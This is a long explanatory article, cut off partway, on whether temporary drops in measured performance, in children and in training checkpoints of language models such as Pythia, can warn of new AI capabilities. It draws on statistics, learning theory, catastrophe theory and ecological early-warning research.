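# Temporary drops in performance as early warnings of new AI capabilities

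## What a dip is and what would make it a warning

Learners sometimes get worse at a task before they master it. A young child learning English may say "went" for a while, then start to say "goed" as well, and later settle on "went". Psychologists call the middle phase overregularization, because the child applies a general rule (add "-ed") to an irregular verb. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, linked these errors to progress because they begin at about the time the child starts to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), found that the errors are rare, at a median of 2.5% of irregular past tenses, but confirmed that an extended period of correct use comes before the first one.

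Some language models go through something similar during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested the Pythia models, an openly released family of language models, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two names. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) started near 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. By training step 2,000 of 143,000, its accuracy had fallen to 31.7%, so it gave the wrong name the higher probability in about two-thirds of the sentences. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%.

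A *dip* is a drop in measured performance below a baseline, followed by a recovery. The baseline is either the learner's own earlier score or chance, the score that guessing would give. To warn of a new capability, above all a dangerous one, dips would have to occur in the first place, be followed by a new capability more often than not, and help predict when it will appear. The child and the Pythia model are evidence only about whether dips occur. Both make good examples because the learner went on to succeed.

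Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, want early warning of new abilities because countermeasures take time. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) lists deception, biological risk and malicious software among the things policymakers would need time to assess and prepare for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that if an ability can appear with a little more training, a reassuring test of a half-trained model offers limited assurance about the finished one. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, the two disagreed about how much warning to expect. Narayanan expected a clear sign before it was too late, and thought that if none came, the most likely reason would be too little measurement of the right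 kind. Cotra thought the risks might emerge much faster and with much less warning.

### Training, checkpoints and scores

To train a language model, developers feed it text in small batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to whatever came next in the text. Each adjustment is called a *step*. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the *loss* measures how badly the model predicts them, so a lower loss is better. At intervals, developers save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, which researchers can later test like a finished model. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, eleven from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a smaller run with checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. These are close together early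 on, when behaviour changes fastest, and further apart later, because saving a copy at every step would take too much storage. Testing the checkpoints can't reveal a dip that begins and ends between two of them.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Grammar tests often pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Random guessing averages 25% with four options and 50% with two.

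Researchers plot such scores in two ways. A curve over training time follows one model through its checkpoints. A curve over model size compares separate models, from small to large, each at the end of its own training. A dip on a size curve means that medium-sized models score below both smaller and larger ones, not that any one model got worse and then recovered. Any warning it holds is for whoever builds the next larger model. When larger models simply do worse, researchers call this inverse scaling. Writers now use "emergent" for sudden gains on either curve, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an emergent ability more narrowly, as one that is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones.

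The two curves are related. Snell and colleagues found that models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters performed alike on the study's tests whenever their losses matched, which let the researchers use checkpoints from one run in place of separately trained models. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case where two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on downstream tasks. A dip over training time is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens as models grow.

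### Four things called a dip

The simplest kind of dip is a fall below the learner's own earlier score. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) covers 705 checkpoints of models trained from scratch. Accuracy on many points of Chinese grammar fell slightly at around 100 million tokens and then rose again. A learner's performance can dip this way and still be mostly right throughout, like that of a child who says "goed" or "breaked" one time in forty.

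A score below chance is different from a dip, because it is compared with guessing rather than with the learner's earlier scores. A model that drops from 80% to 60% on a two-option test has got worse but is still above chance, which is 50%. The Pythia model's 31.7% is well below chance.

Some writers also call it a dip when the loss rises but accuracy stays the same. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.24 and some steps later 0.15, with the same wrong option ahead both times. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on that question, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, has risen from 1.43 to 1.90. Loss can also fall while accuracy on one skill gets worse, because an average over all kinds of text can hide the decline. The Pythia model's loss on ordinary text kept falling,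 from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, across the checkpoints at which it did worst on the names.

Finally, an internal measure can fall. An *induction head* is an attention component (a part of the network that draws on earlier tokens) that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. Researchers score how strongly a component does this. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that a small Pythia model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. Such a fall counts as a dip only if the score recovers. A change inside the network also need not show in behaviour at the same time.

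On any measure, a single score from a U-shaped curve (good, then worse, then good again) is ambiguous. Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013) illustrate this in *U-Shaped Development* with an aiming test on which children aged 4.5, 5.5 and 8.5 reached the same level. Likewise, a checkpoint that scores 25% on a four-option test may come from a model that has learned nothing yet, one that is getting worse, or one that is recovering. Pauls and colleagues also leave open whether some of the U-shaped curves reported in children are artefacts, since the shape can change with how often psychologists test the children.

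### What a score below chance reveals

A learner that doesn't know the answers scores near chance. To score reliably lower, it must respond to something that separates right answers from wrong ones, and then pick the wrong ones. Clinicians have long used this fact to test people who may be feigning memory loss or deafness. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes two-option tests in which someone with a real impairment scores at chance, while someone who recognises the right answers and avoids them scores below it. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models and treats an accuracy of zero as structured avoidance of the correct option rather than guessing.

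A model can do this without a motive. The Pythia model tended to favour the name that occurs twice, which is always the wrong answer in these sentences. It had picked up a relevant feature, repetition, but used it to favour a name instead of ruling it out.

How much a below-chance score reveals about the correct answers depends on the number of options. With two, anyone who reversed the Pythia model's choices would have been right 68.3% of the time. With four options and a score of 18%, the best one can do is reject the model's choice and guess among the other three. That would be right about 27% of the time (82% divided by three), barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among all four. Simpler explanations also have to be ruled out. A model that always answers "A" will score below 25% on a four-option test if fewer than a quarter of the correct answers are A, which is why Dahiya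 and Blondin balanced the order of the names. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020), which works out the statistics for hearing tests, mentions faulty equipment and honest systematic errors as well as deliberate avoidance. A score below chance therefore establishes a systematic preference that leads to wrong answers, but other evidence is needed to show whether a correct ability is developing underneath it.

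The remaining explanation is luck. If a model is guessing, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of a right answer and n is the number of questions. With 200 four-option questions, that is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 3 percentage points. A score of 18% means 36 right answers, while guessing would produce 50 on average. Under the binomial distribution, a guesser has about a 1% chance of scoring that low or lower.

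A 1% chance of a false dip at each checkpoint adds up over a whole run. Over 154 independently scored checkpoints, a model that only guessed would produce one or two scores of 18% or lower on average, and the probability of at least one is above 80%. To keep the risk of any false dip in the run to 5%, an evaluator would have to ignore scores above roughly 15%. In practice, the checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones answer the same questions in much the same way. Lucky and unlucky scores therefore come in clumps, and two adjacent low scores are much weaker evidence of a real dip than two independent ones.

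Low scores are more likely to occur by chance on short tests. Steffens and colleagues report that random guessing on 20 four-option questions gets two or fewer right about 9% of the time. Longer tests mostly solve this. With 2,000 questions, the standard error shrinks to 1 point, so a score of 18% is seven standard errors below chance. Another safeguard is to find the low checkpoint with one set of questions and score it with another. Dahiya and Blondin did this with separate sets of names, and the same checkpoint scored lowest again.

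### Abruptness and the choice of metric

A warning is most useful when a capability would otherwise appear suddenly, but how sudden it looks depends partly on the metric. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent leaps between smaller and larger models come from scoring that gives no partial credit. For example, if a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with independent probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Small test sets also hid some of the ability of smaller models. When Schaeffer and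 colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smaller GPT-3 models did better than chance.

Later work narrowed the claim. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of the correct option. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. Snell and colleagues saw the same on two benchmarks, and added that the quantity people care about in practice may itself be all-or-nothing. By late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributed only some reported leaps to the choice of metric, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs.

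The dispute mostly passed over a version of this problem that affects dips. Exact-match scoring can exaggerate a rise, but it cannot turn steady improvement on every token into a fall, since p⁵ rises whenever p does. Multiple-choice grading can lower a model's score even as the model gives the right answer more probability. If the right option goes from 2% to 5% while a wrong one goes from 1% to 8%, the grade on that question drops from 1 to 0. A dip in accuracy may therefore mean only that a wrong answer gained more probability than the right one, and one can find this out only by looking at the probabilities.

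### Onset, lead time and alarms

To score a dip as a warning, we must first define the event it is supposed to warn of. The *onset* of a capability is the first point at which its score passes a fixed criterion and stays above it. Howe, who forecast when small networks would learn to continue repeated sequences, first set the criterion at half of each run's maximum score. An outlier late in one series of checkpoints made that definition unusable, so Howe switched to requiring an absolute score on two evaluations in a row.

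*Lead time* is the interval between an alarm and the onset it announces. The *hit rate* is the share of onsets that an alarm preceded, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without an onset in which the alarm sounded. Neither rate means much alone, since an alarm that always sounded would have a perfect hit rate. In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues review, testing for scores below chance detects 40 to 60% of people who feign an impairment and wrongly flags about 5% of those who do not. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires cases in which the capability never arrived, so it can't be done with dips gathered only from models that went on to succeed. How far to trust any one alarm also depends on how common onsets are.

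A sign can track the timing of an onset closely and still be useless as a warning. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed and compared two alarms. One went off when an attention component that attends to the preceding token had formed, and the other when the training loss crossed a threshold. Both ranked the 30 runs by onset equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But the attention alarm gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run, while the loss alarm gave 50, which Howe calls "a nowcast, not a forecast". The small bump in the loss curve that accompanies the formation of induction heads in language models is also useless as a warning, because it falls in the same narrow window as the jump in the model's use of earlier text. Even for a *precursor*, a measurable change that does come before onset, nearly all the evidence is retrospective, because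 researchers started from the finished capability and searched backwards through the checkpoints.

A dip in the capability's own score is difficult to use as a warning, because a fall counts as a dip only once the score has recovered, and the recovery may be the onset of the capability. Someone watching a training run live sees only the fall, and cannot yet tell whether it is a dip, a permanent loss of the skill, or a chance result on 200 questions. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the score was lowest at step 2,000 and had begun to recover by the next saved checkpoint.

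## Theories of why learners get worse before they get better

A theory of why a learner's performance falls could help predict whether it will recover and how long that will take. Psychologists and mathematicians have proposed several, and they disagree about whether a fall must come before a new ability. None of the theories lets an observer predict from the fall alone when the new ability will arrive, although one comes close once the recovery has begun.

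### A better rule that is still incomplete

A child may abandon a crude rule that happened to work and adopt a better one that doesn't work yet. The standard example is the balance-scale task. An experimenter props up a beam, puts weights on one peg on each side of the pivot, and asks the child whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance when the props are removed. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product (its torque) goes down.

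In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children work through four rules, which Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe as follows. A child on Rule I compares the numbers of weights and ignores distance. Rule II brings in distance, but only to break a tie when the numbers are equal. A child on Rule III always considers both, and guesses when one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance. Rule IV is the correct multiplication. The rules differ most on these conflict problems, where the expected percentages of correct answers are:

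| Conflict problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side with more weights goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Side with greater distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Beam balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Average of the three | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 |

*A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996) points out that children's accuracy on some balance-scale problems follows a U-shaped curve. For example, if three weights sit on the second peg on one side and one weight sits on the fifth peg on the other, the torques are 6 and 5, so the side with three weights goes down. A child using Rule I considers only weight and gets this right without understanding why. A child using Rule III has learned that distance matters but can't yet combine it with weight, and is right one time in three, the rate expected from guessing among three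 possible answers.

In the other rows, the same change of rule looks like progress, with scores rising from 0% to chance. These gains exactly cancel the loss in the average, so a test with equal numbers of the three types would show a flat 33% through three rules and then a jump to 100%. Testers can see the dip only if they sort the problems by type, which requires a good idea of how the ability works before any learner has it.

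On this theory, the dip comes before the new ability because Rule III lies between the crude rule and the correct one. But the table has no time axis, so it sets no limit on how long a child can stay on Rule III. Hofman and colleagues note that many adults still don't use multiplication to solve these problems. James McClelland's 1989 neural network followed the U-shaped curve in the top row, but Schmidt and Ling report that it never performed consistently at the level of Rule IV. Later networks did reach that level consistently.

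Some children also seem to use an addition rule, which compares the sum of weight and distance on each side. For three weights on the second peg against one on the fifth, the sums are 5 and 6, so the rule gives the wrong answer. For four weights on the second peg against two on the third, the sums are 6 and 5, so it gives the right one. Hofman and colleagues therefore split conflict problems into those that addition solves, with an expected score of 100% for these children, and those it doesn't, with an expected score of 0%. A tester who used only problems that addition solves would record a full recovery in a child who has never multiplied weight by distance. On the other problems, the same child would seem to have got worse again, from 33% to below chance.

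A rival to the view that children follow rules is that they give each dimension some importance and gradually change how much each one counts. In a simple version tested by Hofman and colleagues, the child calculates k × (difference in weight) + (1 − k) × (difference in distance), where k is the importance of weight, and answers "balance" when the result is close to zero. In the problem with three weights against one, the heavier side is ahead by 2 on weight and behind by 3 on distance, which gives 5k − 3. At k = 0.9 the result is 1.5 and the child picks the correct side. At k = 0.5 it is −0.5 and the child picks the wrong one. A gradual shift of attention towards distance therefore causes an abrupt failure on this problem, and shifting further moves the result further below zero. To recover, the child has to shift back or start multiplying, so extending the trend that caused the fall would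 never predict the recovery.

The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. For 779 children who took a paper test, a model with distinct rules fitted best. For 808 children who played an online version with time pressure, rewards and immediate feedback, a model combining the two views fitted best. Schmidt and Ling also describe Ferretti and Butterfield's earlier finding that children did better when the two torques differed more, enough that the same child could appear to be at a higher stage on one set of problems than on another. The apparent depth of a dip also depends on how the test is designed.

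Very different programs can reproduce the U-shaped curve, so the curve is weak evidence for any one mechanism. Schmidt and Ling reproduced it with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that a program builds from examples. They allowed the tree to add a branch only if enough training examples fell under it, then lowered that minimum step by step. As the trees became finer, scores on the top-row problems fell and then recovered. The researchers chose the schedule for lowering the minimum, so the timing of the dip was built into the model. Researchers have similarly suggested that scores fall among larger language models because the models may learn an easier "distractor" task before the intended one.

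### Broad structure before detail

Rogers, Rakison and McClelland suggested in 2004 that one general learning process can produce a U-shaped curve without separate rules, if it slowly masters material that has both regularities and exceptions. The regular pattern is stronger in the data, so the learner picks it up first and applies it to the exceptions as well.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the mathematics for a simplified network with two layers of connections. The network is linear, which means that each layer only multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. Suppose it has to learn which properties belong to which items, such as that a canary can fly and a salmon can swim. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent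 components, each with a strength s. Broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, explain more of the data and have a larger s than finer ones, such as bird versus fish.

For each component, let p and q be the weights in the first and second layer. Their product a = pq is how much of the component the network has learned, and training moves it towards s. The correction to each weight is proportional to the remaining error and to the other weight:

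τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ sets the unit of time. If p and q start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as the error runs out. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·E/(E − 1 + s/a₀), with E = exp(2st/τ).

The network has learned half of a component when a = s/2, which happens at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). If a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the network reaches this halfway point at about 1.33 for a broad component with s = 3 and at about 3.45 for a detail with s = 1.

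A network that learns broad distinctions before finer ones gets exceptions wrong in the meantime. Its prediction for any item and property is a sum of contributions from all components, and some can raise the prediction while others lower it. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) trained a network on a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network's estimate that a salmon can fly first increased and then decreased, because the two broader components raised it well before the component separating birds from fish lowered it. They compare this with children who are sure that worms have bones, a belief nobody could have taught them.

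To see the timing, suppose that the broad component pushes an exception towards the wrong answer with a force of 1 once the network has learned it fully, and that the detail pushes towards the right answer with a force of 2. With the strengths above, this happens:

| Time | Progress on broad component | Progress on detail | Net push on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 (no real preference) |
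| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.10 towards wrong |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.88 towards wrong |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.42 towards wrong |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.50 towards right |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.91 towards right |

The network begins with almost no preference, then strongly prefers the wrong answer, and switches to the right one at about 3.45. The Pythia model's accuracy on the names followed the same pattern, but the pattern alone can't show that the same process caused it.

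Here, too, the dip comes before the new ability, but its start indicates only when the network learns the first, broad component. Reducing the detail's strength from 1 to 0.5 moves the detail's halfway point from 3.45 to 6.2, and reducing it to 0.1 moves that point to 23. If nothing in the training data distinguishes the exception, the network never learns to get it right. In all of these cases, the fall begins at the same time and looks nearly the same because the broad component causes it.

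The recovery is more informative, if someone measures the strength of the preference and not just whether the answer is right. Accuracy on the exception is zero from early in training until time 3.45, but the push towards the wrong answer starts shrinking soon after time 2. It drops from its full value of 1 to 0.74 by time 2.5 and 0.42 by time 3. The correction has therefore grown from 0.26 to 0.58, a factor of about 2.2 in half a unit of time. If it keeps multiplying at that rate, it will reach 1 and cancel the wrong preference at about 3.35, close to the true 3.45. This forecast needs clean measurements and a single component that hasn't yet reached its slow final phase, and it is only possible after the wrong preference has begun to weaken.

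The theory also allows a forecast that doesn't depend on a dip, because anyone who knows s, a₀ and τ can calculate the halfway point before training starts. For a toy list of animals and plants, s can be calculated directly from the data, but nobody knows what the relevant component is for a dangerous capability in a language model, or how strong it is.

This mechanism requires a deep network. In a network with one layer of weights, each component approaches its final value as 1 − exp(−t/τ), whatever its strength, so the network learns the detail at the same rate as the broad component, and the exception in the table above would never go wrong. Saxe and colleagues proved that such shallow networks never show these temporary false beliefs. In the deep network, an exception can get worse while the total error keeps falling, because training reduces the error summed over all items, even if the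 error on a few of them rises for a while. The Pythia model's loss also kept falling during its dip.

This sort of dip affects only some items. Said (2023) makes the same observation about children in *Double descent in human learning*, and contrasts it with double descent, in which a model's overall performance on unseen examples gets better, then worse, then better again as it gains parameters or trains for longer. In linear regression, the simplest case, performance is worst when the model has about as many parameters as training examples. At that point it can only just fit the data, with no alternative fits that might generalise better. Counting parameters and examples therefore predicts where the dip will be, but after the dip the model gets better at the same task rather than gaining a new ability.

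It is unclear how far results for linear networks carry over to real ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which builds on this theory, notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear relations between input and output, however many layers they have. But depth changes the course of learning in them as it does in ordinary networks. The exact solution also assumes small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations of a nonlinear network that learned 32 items with 1,000 features each. The learning curves were similar, though they cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem. Later experiments on small networks tested the theory under harder conditions, using rule-and-exception data and grokking (success on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples).

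### Learners that have to go backwards

The theories so far explain how a dip can happen. In *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, Carlucci and Case ask whether a learner could always avoid one. They use E. Mark Gold's mathematical model of language learning, in which a language is a set of sentences, which one can represent as numbers. The learner receives the sentences one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. After each one it guesses a grammar, meaning a program that generates exactly the sentences of some language. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. A U-shape occurs when the learner guesses a correct grammar, abandons it for a wrong one, and later returns to a correct one.

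Suppose a learner sees 2, 4 and 6 and guesses that the language it is learning contains all even numbers. It must also be able to learn the language that contains only 2, 4 and 6, so if the same three numbers keep coming, it eventually has to switch to that smaller language. If 8 and 10 then appear, it has to switch back. If the language was the even numbers all along, the learner was right, then wrong, then right again.

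A more cautious learner could avoid this by starting with the smaller guess. The theorems concern collections of languages for which no amount of caution helps, and whether such collections exist depends on the exact standard of success and on what the learner can remember:

| Standard of success, or limit on memory | Are U-shapes ever unavoidable? |
|---|---|
| Settle on a single correct grammar | No |
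| End up alternating among a limited number of correct grammars (two or more) | Yes |
| Give only correct grammars in the end, perhaps infinitely many different ones | Yes |
| Settle on one grammar, remembering only the latest guess and the current sentence | No |
| Settle on one grammar, with a memory that has two possible states | No |
| The same with three possible states | Yes |
| Settle on one grammar, with no memory except a fixed number of questions about whether a sentence has come up before | Yes |
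| Settle on one grammar, remembering the latest guess and a fixed number of past sentences | Unknown (Carlucci and Case expect yes) |

The proof for the second row is short. Suppose a learner ends up alternating among a few correct grammars and never goes through a U-shape. A second learner can copy each of its guesses the first time it appears and ignore repeats. Once the first learner guesses correctly, all its later guesses are correct too, and only finitely many of them are new, so the second learner settles on a single correct grammar. Any collection of languages that can be learned by alternating without U-shapes can therefore also be learned by settling on one grammar. But some collections are known to be learnable only by alternating, so a learner that succeeds on one of them must go through a U-shape on at least one of its languages.

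These results don't show that dips are warnings of new capabilities. A learner that must go through a U-shape does so for at least one language in the collection, in at least one order of presentation. It may learn many others without a dip, so the absence of a dip doesn't rule out success. Going through a U-shape on one language also doesn't imply that the learner will succeed on others. A learner that recovers returns to a language it had already identified. Abandoning the correct guess is useful because it would have let the learner identify a different language if the sentences had come from that one.

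The theory also doesn't predict timing. Gold required only that the learner be right from some point on, and neither the learner nor an observer needs to be able to tell when that point has passed. In this setting, a grammar can be wrong and still answer nearly every test question correctly, so some U-shapes would not visibly lower a score.

Carlucci and Case are cautious about applying the results to children. Many of the proofs use artificial languages whose sentences contain coded descriptions of their own grammars. Case has conjectured that natural examples exist wherever these artificial ones do, but finding natural languages that require U-shapes is still an open challenge. Carlucci and Case also note that the learner in one of their main proofs starts with the general rule and retreats to a short list, while a child starts with memorised words and moves on to the rule.

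### Tipping points

A different tradition treats a new ability as a sudden shift between two stable states, like the collapse of a fishery. In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar applied catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies such shifts, to children's cognitive development. The model they used is the cusp. One form of it is

dx/dt = h + bx − x³,

where x is the level of performance, h is a slowly changing push towards the higher level, and b controls whether two separate levels exist. When b is positive and 27h² is less than 4b³, performance can be stable at either a low or a high level, with an unstable level in between.

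With b = 3, both levels exist as long as h is between −2 and 2. As h rises from −2 to 2, x on the low level rises from −2 to −1. The low level then disappears, and x jumps to 2. If h then falls, performance stays high until h is back at −2. A child who has just made the jump would therefore not lose the new ability at the first setback. Average performance rises all the way to the jump, so this account does not explain overregularization or the fall on the balance scale.

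What changes before the jump is how fast performance recovers from small disturbances, such as a distraction or a lucky guess. Call the recovery rate λ. When performance is slightly off its stable level, the gap shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt). As the tipping point approaches, λ falls towards zero. This is critical slowing down. If random disturbances of size σ keep arriving, performance varies around its average with a variance of σ²/(2λ), and two measurements taken Δt apart have a correlation of exp(−λΔt), known as the autocorrelation. With σ = 1 and Δt = 1:

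| | λ = 1 (far from the tipping point) | λ = 0.1 (close to it) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for half of a disturbance to fade | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The theory thus predicts more variable scores without a lower average. Both low and high scores become more common. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a score at least 1.5 below the average turns up about 2% of the time when λ is 1 and 25% when it is 0.1. An evaluator who looked only for dips would pick up part of this signal but miss the high scores, which are equally informative. These dips would also be random, unlike those on the balance scale, which reflect a half-finished rule.

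Slowing down comes before the jump, but it is a poor guide to when the jump will happen. In the example with b = 3, λ starts at 9. It is still 6 when h has covered half the distance to the tipping point, and about 4 at three-quarters. It falls to 1 only in the last 2% of the distance and to 0.1 in the last 0.02%, so the strongest signal comes very late. Even then, predicting the date of the jump requires knowing how fast h is moving, which can't be read directly from a series of scores.

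It is also unclear whether learning in neural networks has tipping points of this kind. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) replicated McClelland's balance-scale simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of sudden transitions between stages, although Schmidt and Ling count the original network among those with a U-shaped curve. Schapiro's later honours thesis presented a different network that did show the signs of a catastrophe, between Rule I and Rule II. Van der Maas and others have looked for the same signs in children, and a later section covers their results. Tipping points and U-shaped curves are separate phenomena, and finding one is not evidence of the other.

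### What ecologists learned about false alarms

Ecologists and climate scientists have the most experience with slowing down as a warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) described growing evidence that the same signals might appear before sudden shifts in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. This made the idea attractive for systems that nobody can model well, and nobody has a good model of how large language models train either.

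In 2012, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* measured how often early warning signals fail. It used data from a simulated population heading for collapse, an experiment in which water fleas were driven towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core that spans the start of a glaciation. For each dataset, the researchers fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. They then tested how well two indicators could distinguish the two sets of series. The first was a rising trend in the variance, and the second was a comparison of how well the two models fitted the data.

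| Record | Hit rate of variance alarm | Hit rate of model comparison | False alarms from variance | False alarms from model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40 measurements) | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas (16 measurements) | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core (121 measurements) | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The hit rates are for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the false-alarm rates are for an alarm that has to catch 90% of the transitions. On the two real records, then, rising variance did no better than chance. The model comparison did much better with a long record, but the test favored it because the artificial series were generated by the same models it was comparing.

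Some transitions give no such warning. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* lists three ways this can happen. An outside shock can push the system into a new state, a run of random disturbances can do the same, or conditions can change too fast for a trend to show. In a training run, a sudden change in the data would be an outside shock.

Studying only systems that went through a transition can produce false warning signs. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, so that no tipping point was approaching. A population died out only if chance took it below a critical size. In the 266 collapses selected for study, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just beforehand, more than in a random sample of the simulations. A population can cross the threshold by chance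 only through an unusual run of losses in quick succession, and such a run looks like the slow recovery expected near a tipping point.

"Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy", by Boettiger and Hastings, is named after a mistake in court, in which a prosecutor shows that the evidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent and concludes that the defendant is very unlikely to be innocent. Someone who collects training runs that ended in a new capability, and then searches their records for dips, risks a similar mistake. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid it. Replicates are easy to run with small networks, as Howe's 30 runs illustrate, but a developer who trains one very large model has none.

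The variance of test scores can change even when nothing is slowing down. The chance variance of a score is largest when the probability of a right answer is one half, so it grows about fivefold as a model improves steadily from 5% to 50% on a test, even without a tipping point. Autocorrelation requires measurements at equal intervals, but the Pythia checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Filling the gaps with estimated scores would make neighbouring values more alike and so raise the autocorrelation that an evaluator would take as a warning.

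## Studies of children who get worse before they get better

Overregularization is the best-documented U-shaped curve. Psychologists have transcribed thousands of past-tense verbs from individual children, in some cases starting well before the child first said "goed".

### How far past tenses fall

*Overregularization in language acquisition* analysed 11,521 irregular past tenses from the everyday speech of 83 children. An earlier version of the analysis, by Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, covered 69 children and defined the error rate as

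errors / (errors + correct irregular past tenses).

"Eated" counts as an error and "ate" as correct. "Yesterday I eat" counts as neither, because the child hasn't tried to mark the past.

Of the 25 children with transcripts of their own, only three had error rates above 8%: Naomi (9%), April (13%) and Abe (23%). A low average could hide a short spell of constant error. A child who made no mistakes for 28 months and then got 96% wrong for one month would average about 3%. But the monthly figures for three children followed over time show no such spell. The error rate in Adam's worst month was 6%, in Sarah's 12% and in Eve's 21%, and even these figures may be too high, since the worst month in any record is partly bad luck. Abe, the extreme case, reached 50%.

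With error rates this low, the drop in performance could be only apparent. If a child gets one irregular past tense in 50 wrong at every age, the first few recordings may contain no errors, and the child will seem to get worse when the first error appears. Marcus and colleagues therefore calculated how likely the early run of correct forms would be if the error rate p were constant. In that case, the chance that the first n irregular past tenses are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ.

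| Child | Correct forms before the first error | Overall error rate | Chance of such a run if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 424 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Sarah | 253 | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| Allison | 30 | 6.1% | 15% |
| Naomi | 16 | 8.7% | 23% |
| Eve | 8 | 7.3% | 54% |

Adam and Sarah did get worse. The other three records are too short to tell. Adam and Sarah also got worse on verbs they already knew. Adam had earlier used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularized, and Sarah had done so for 15 of 26.

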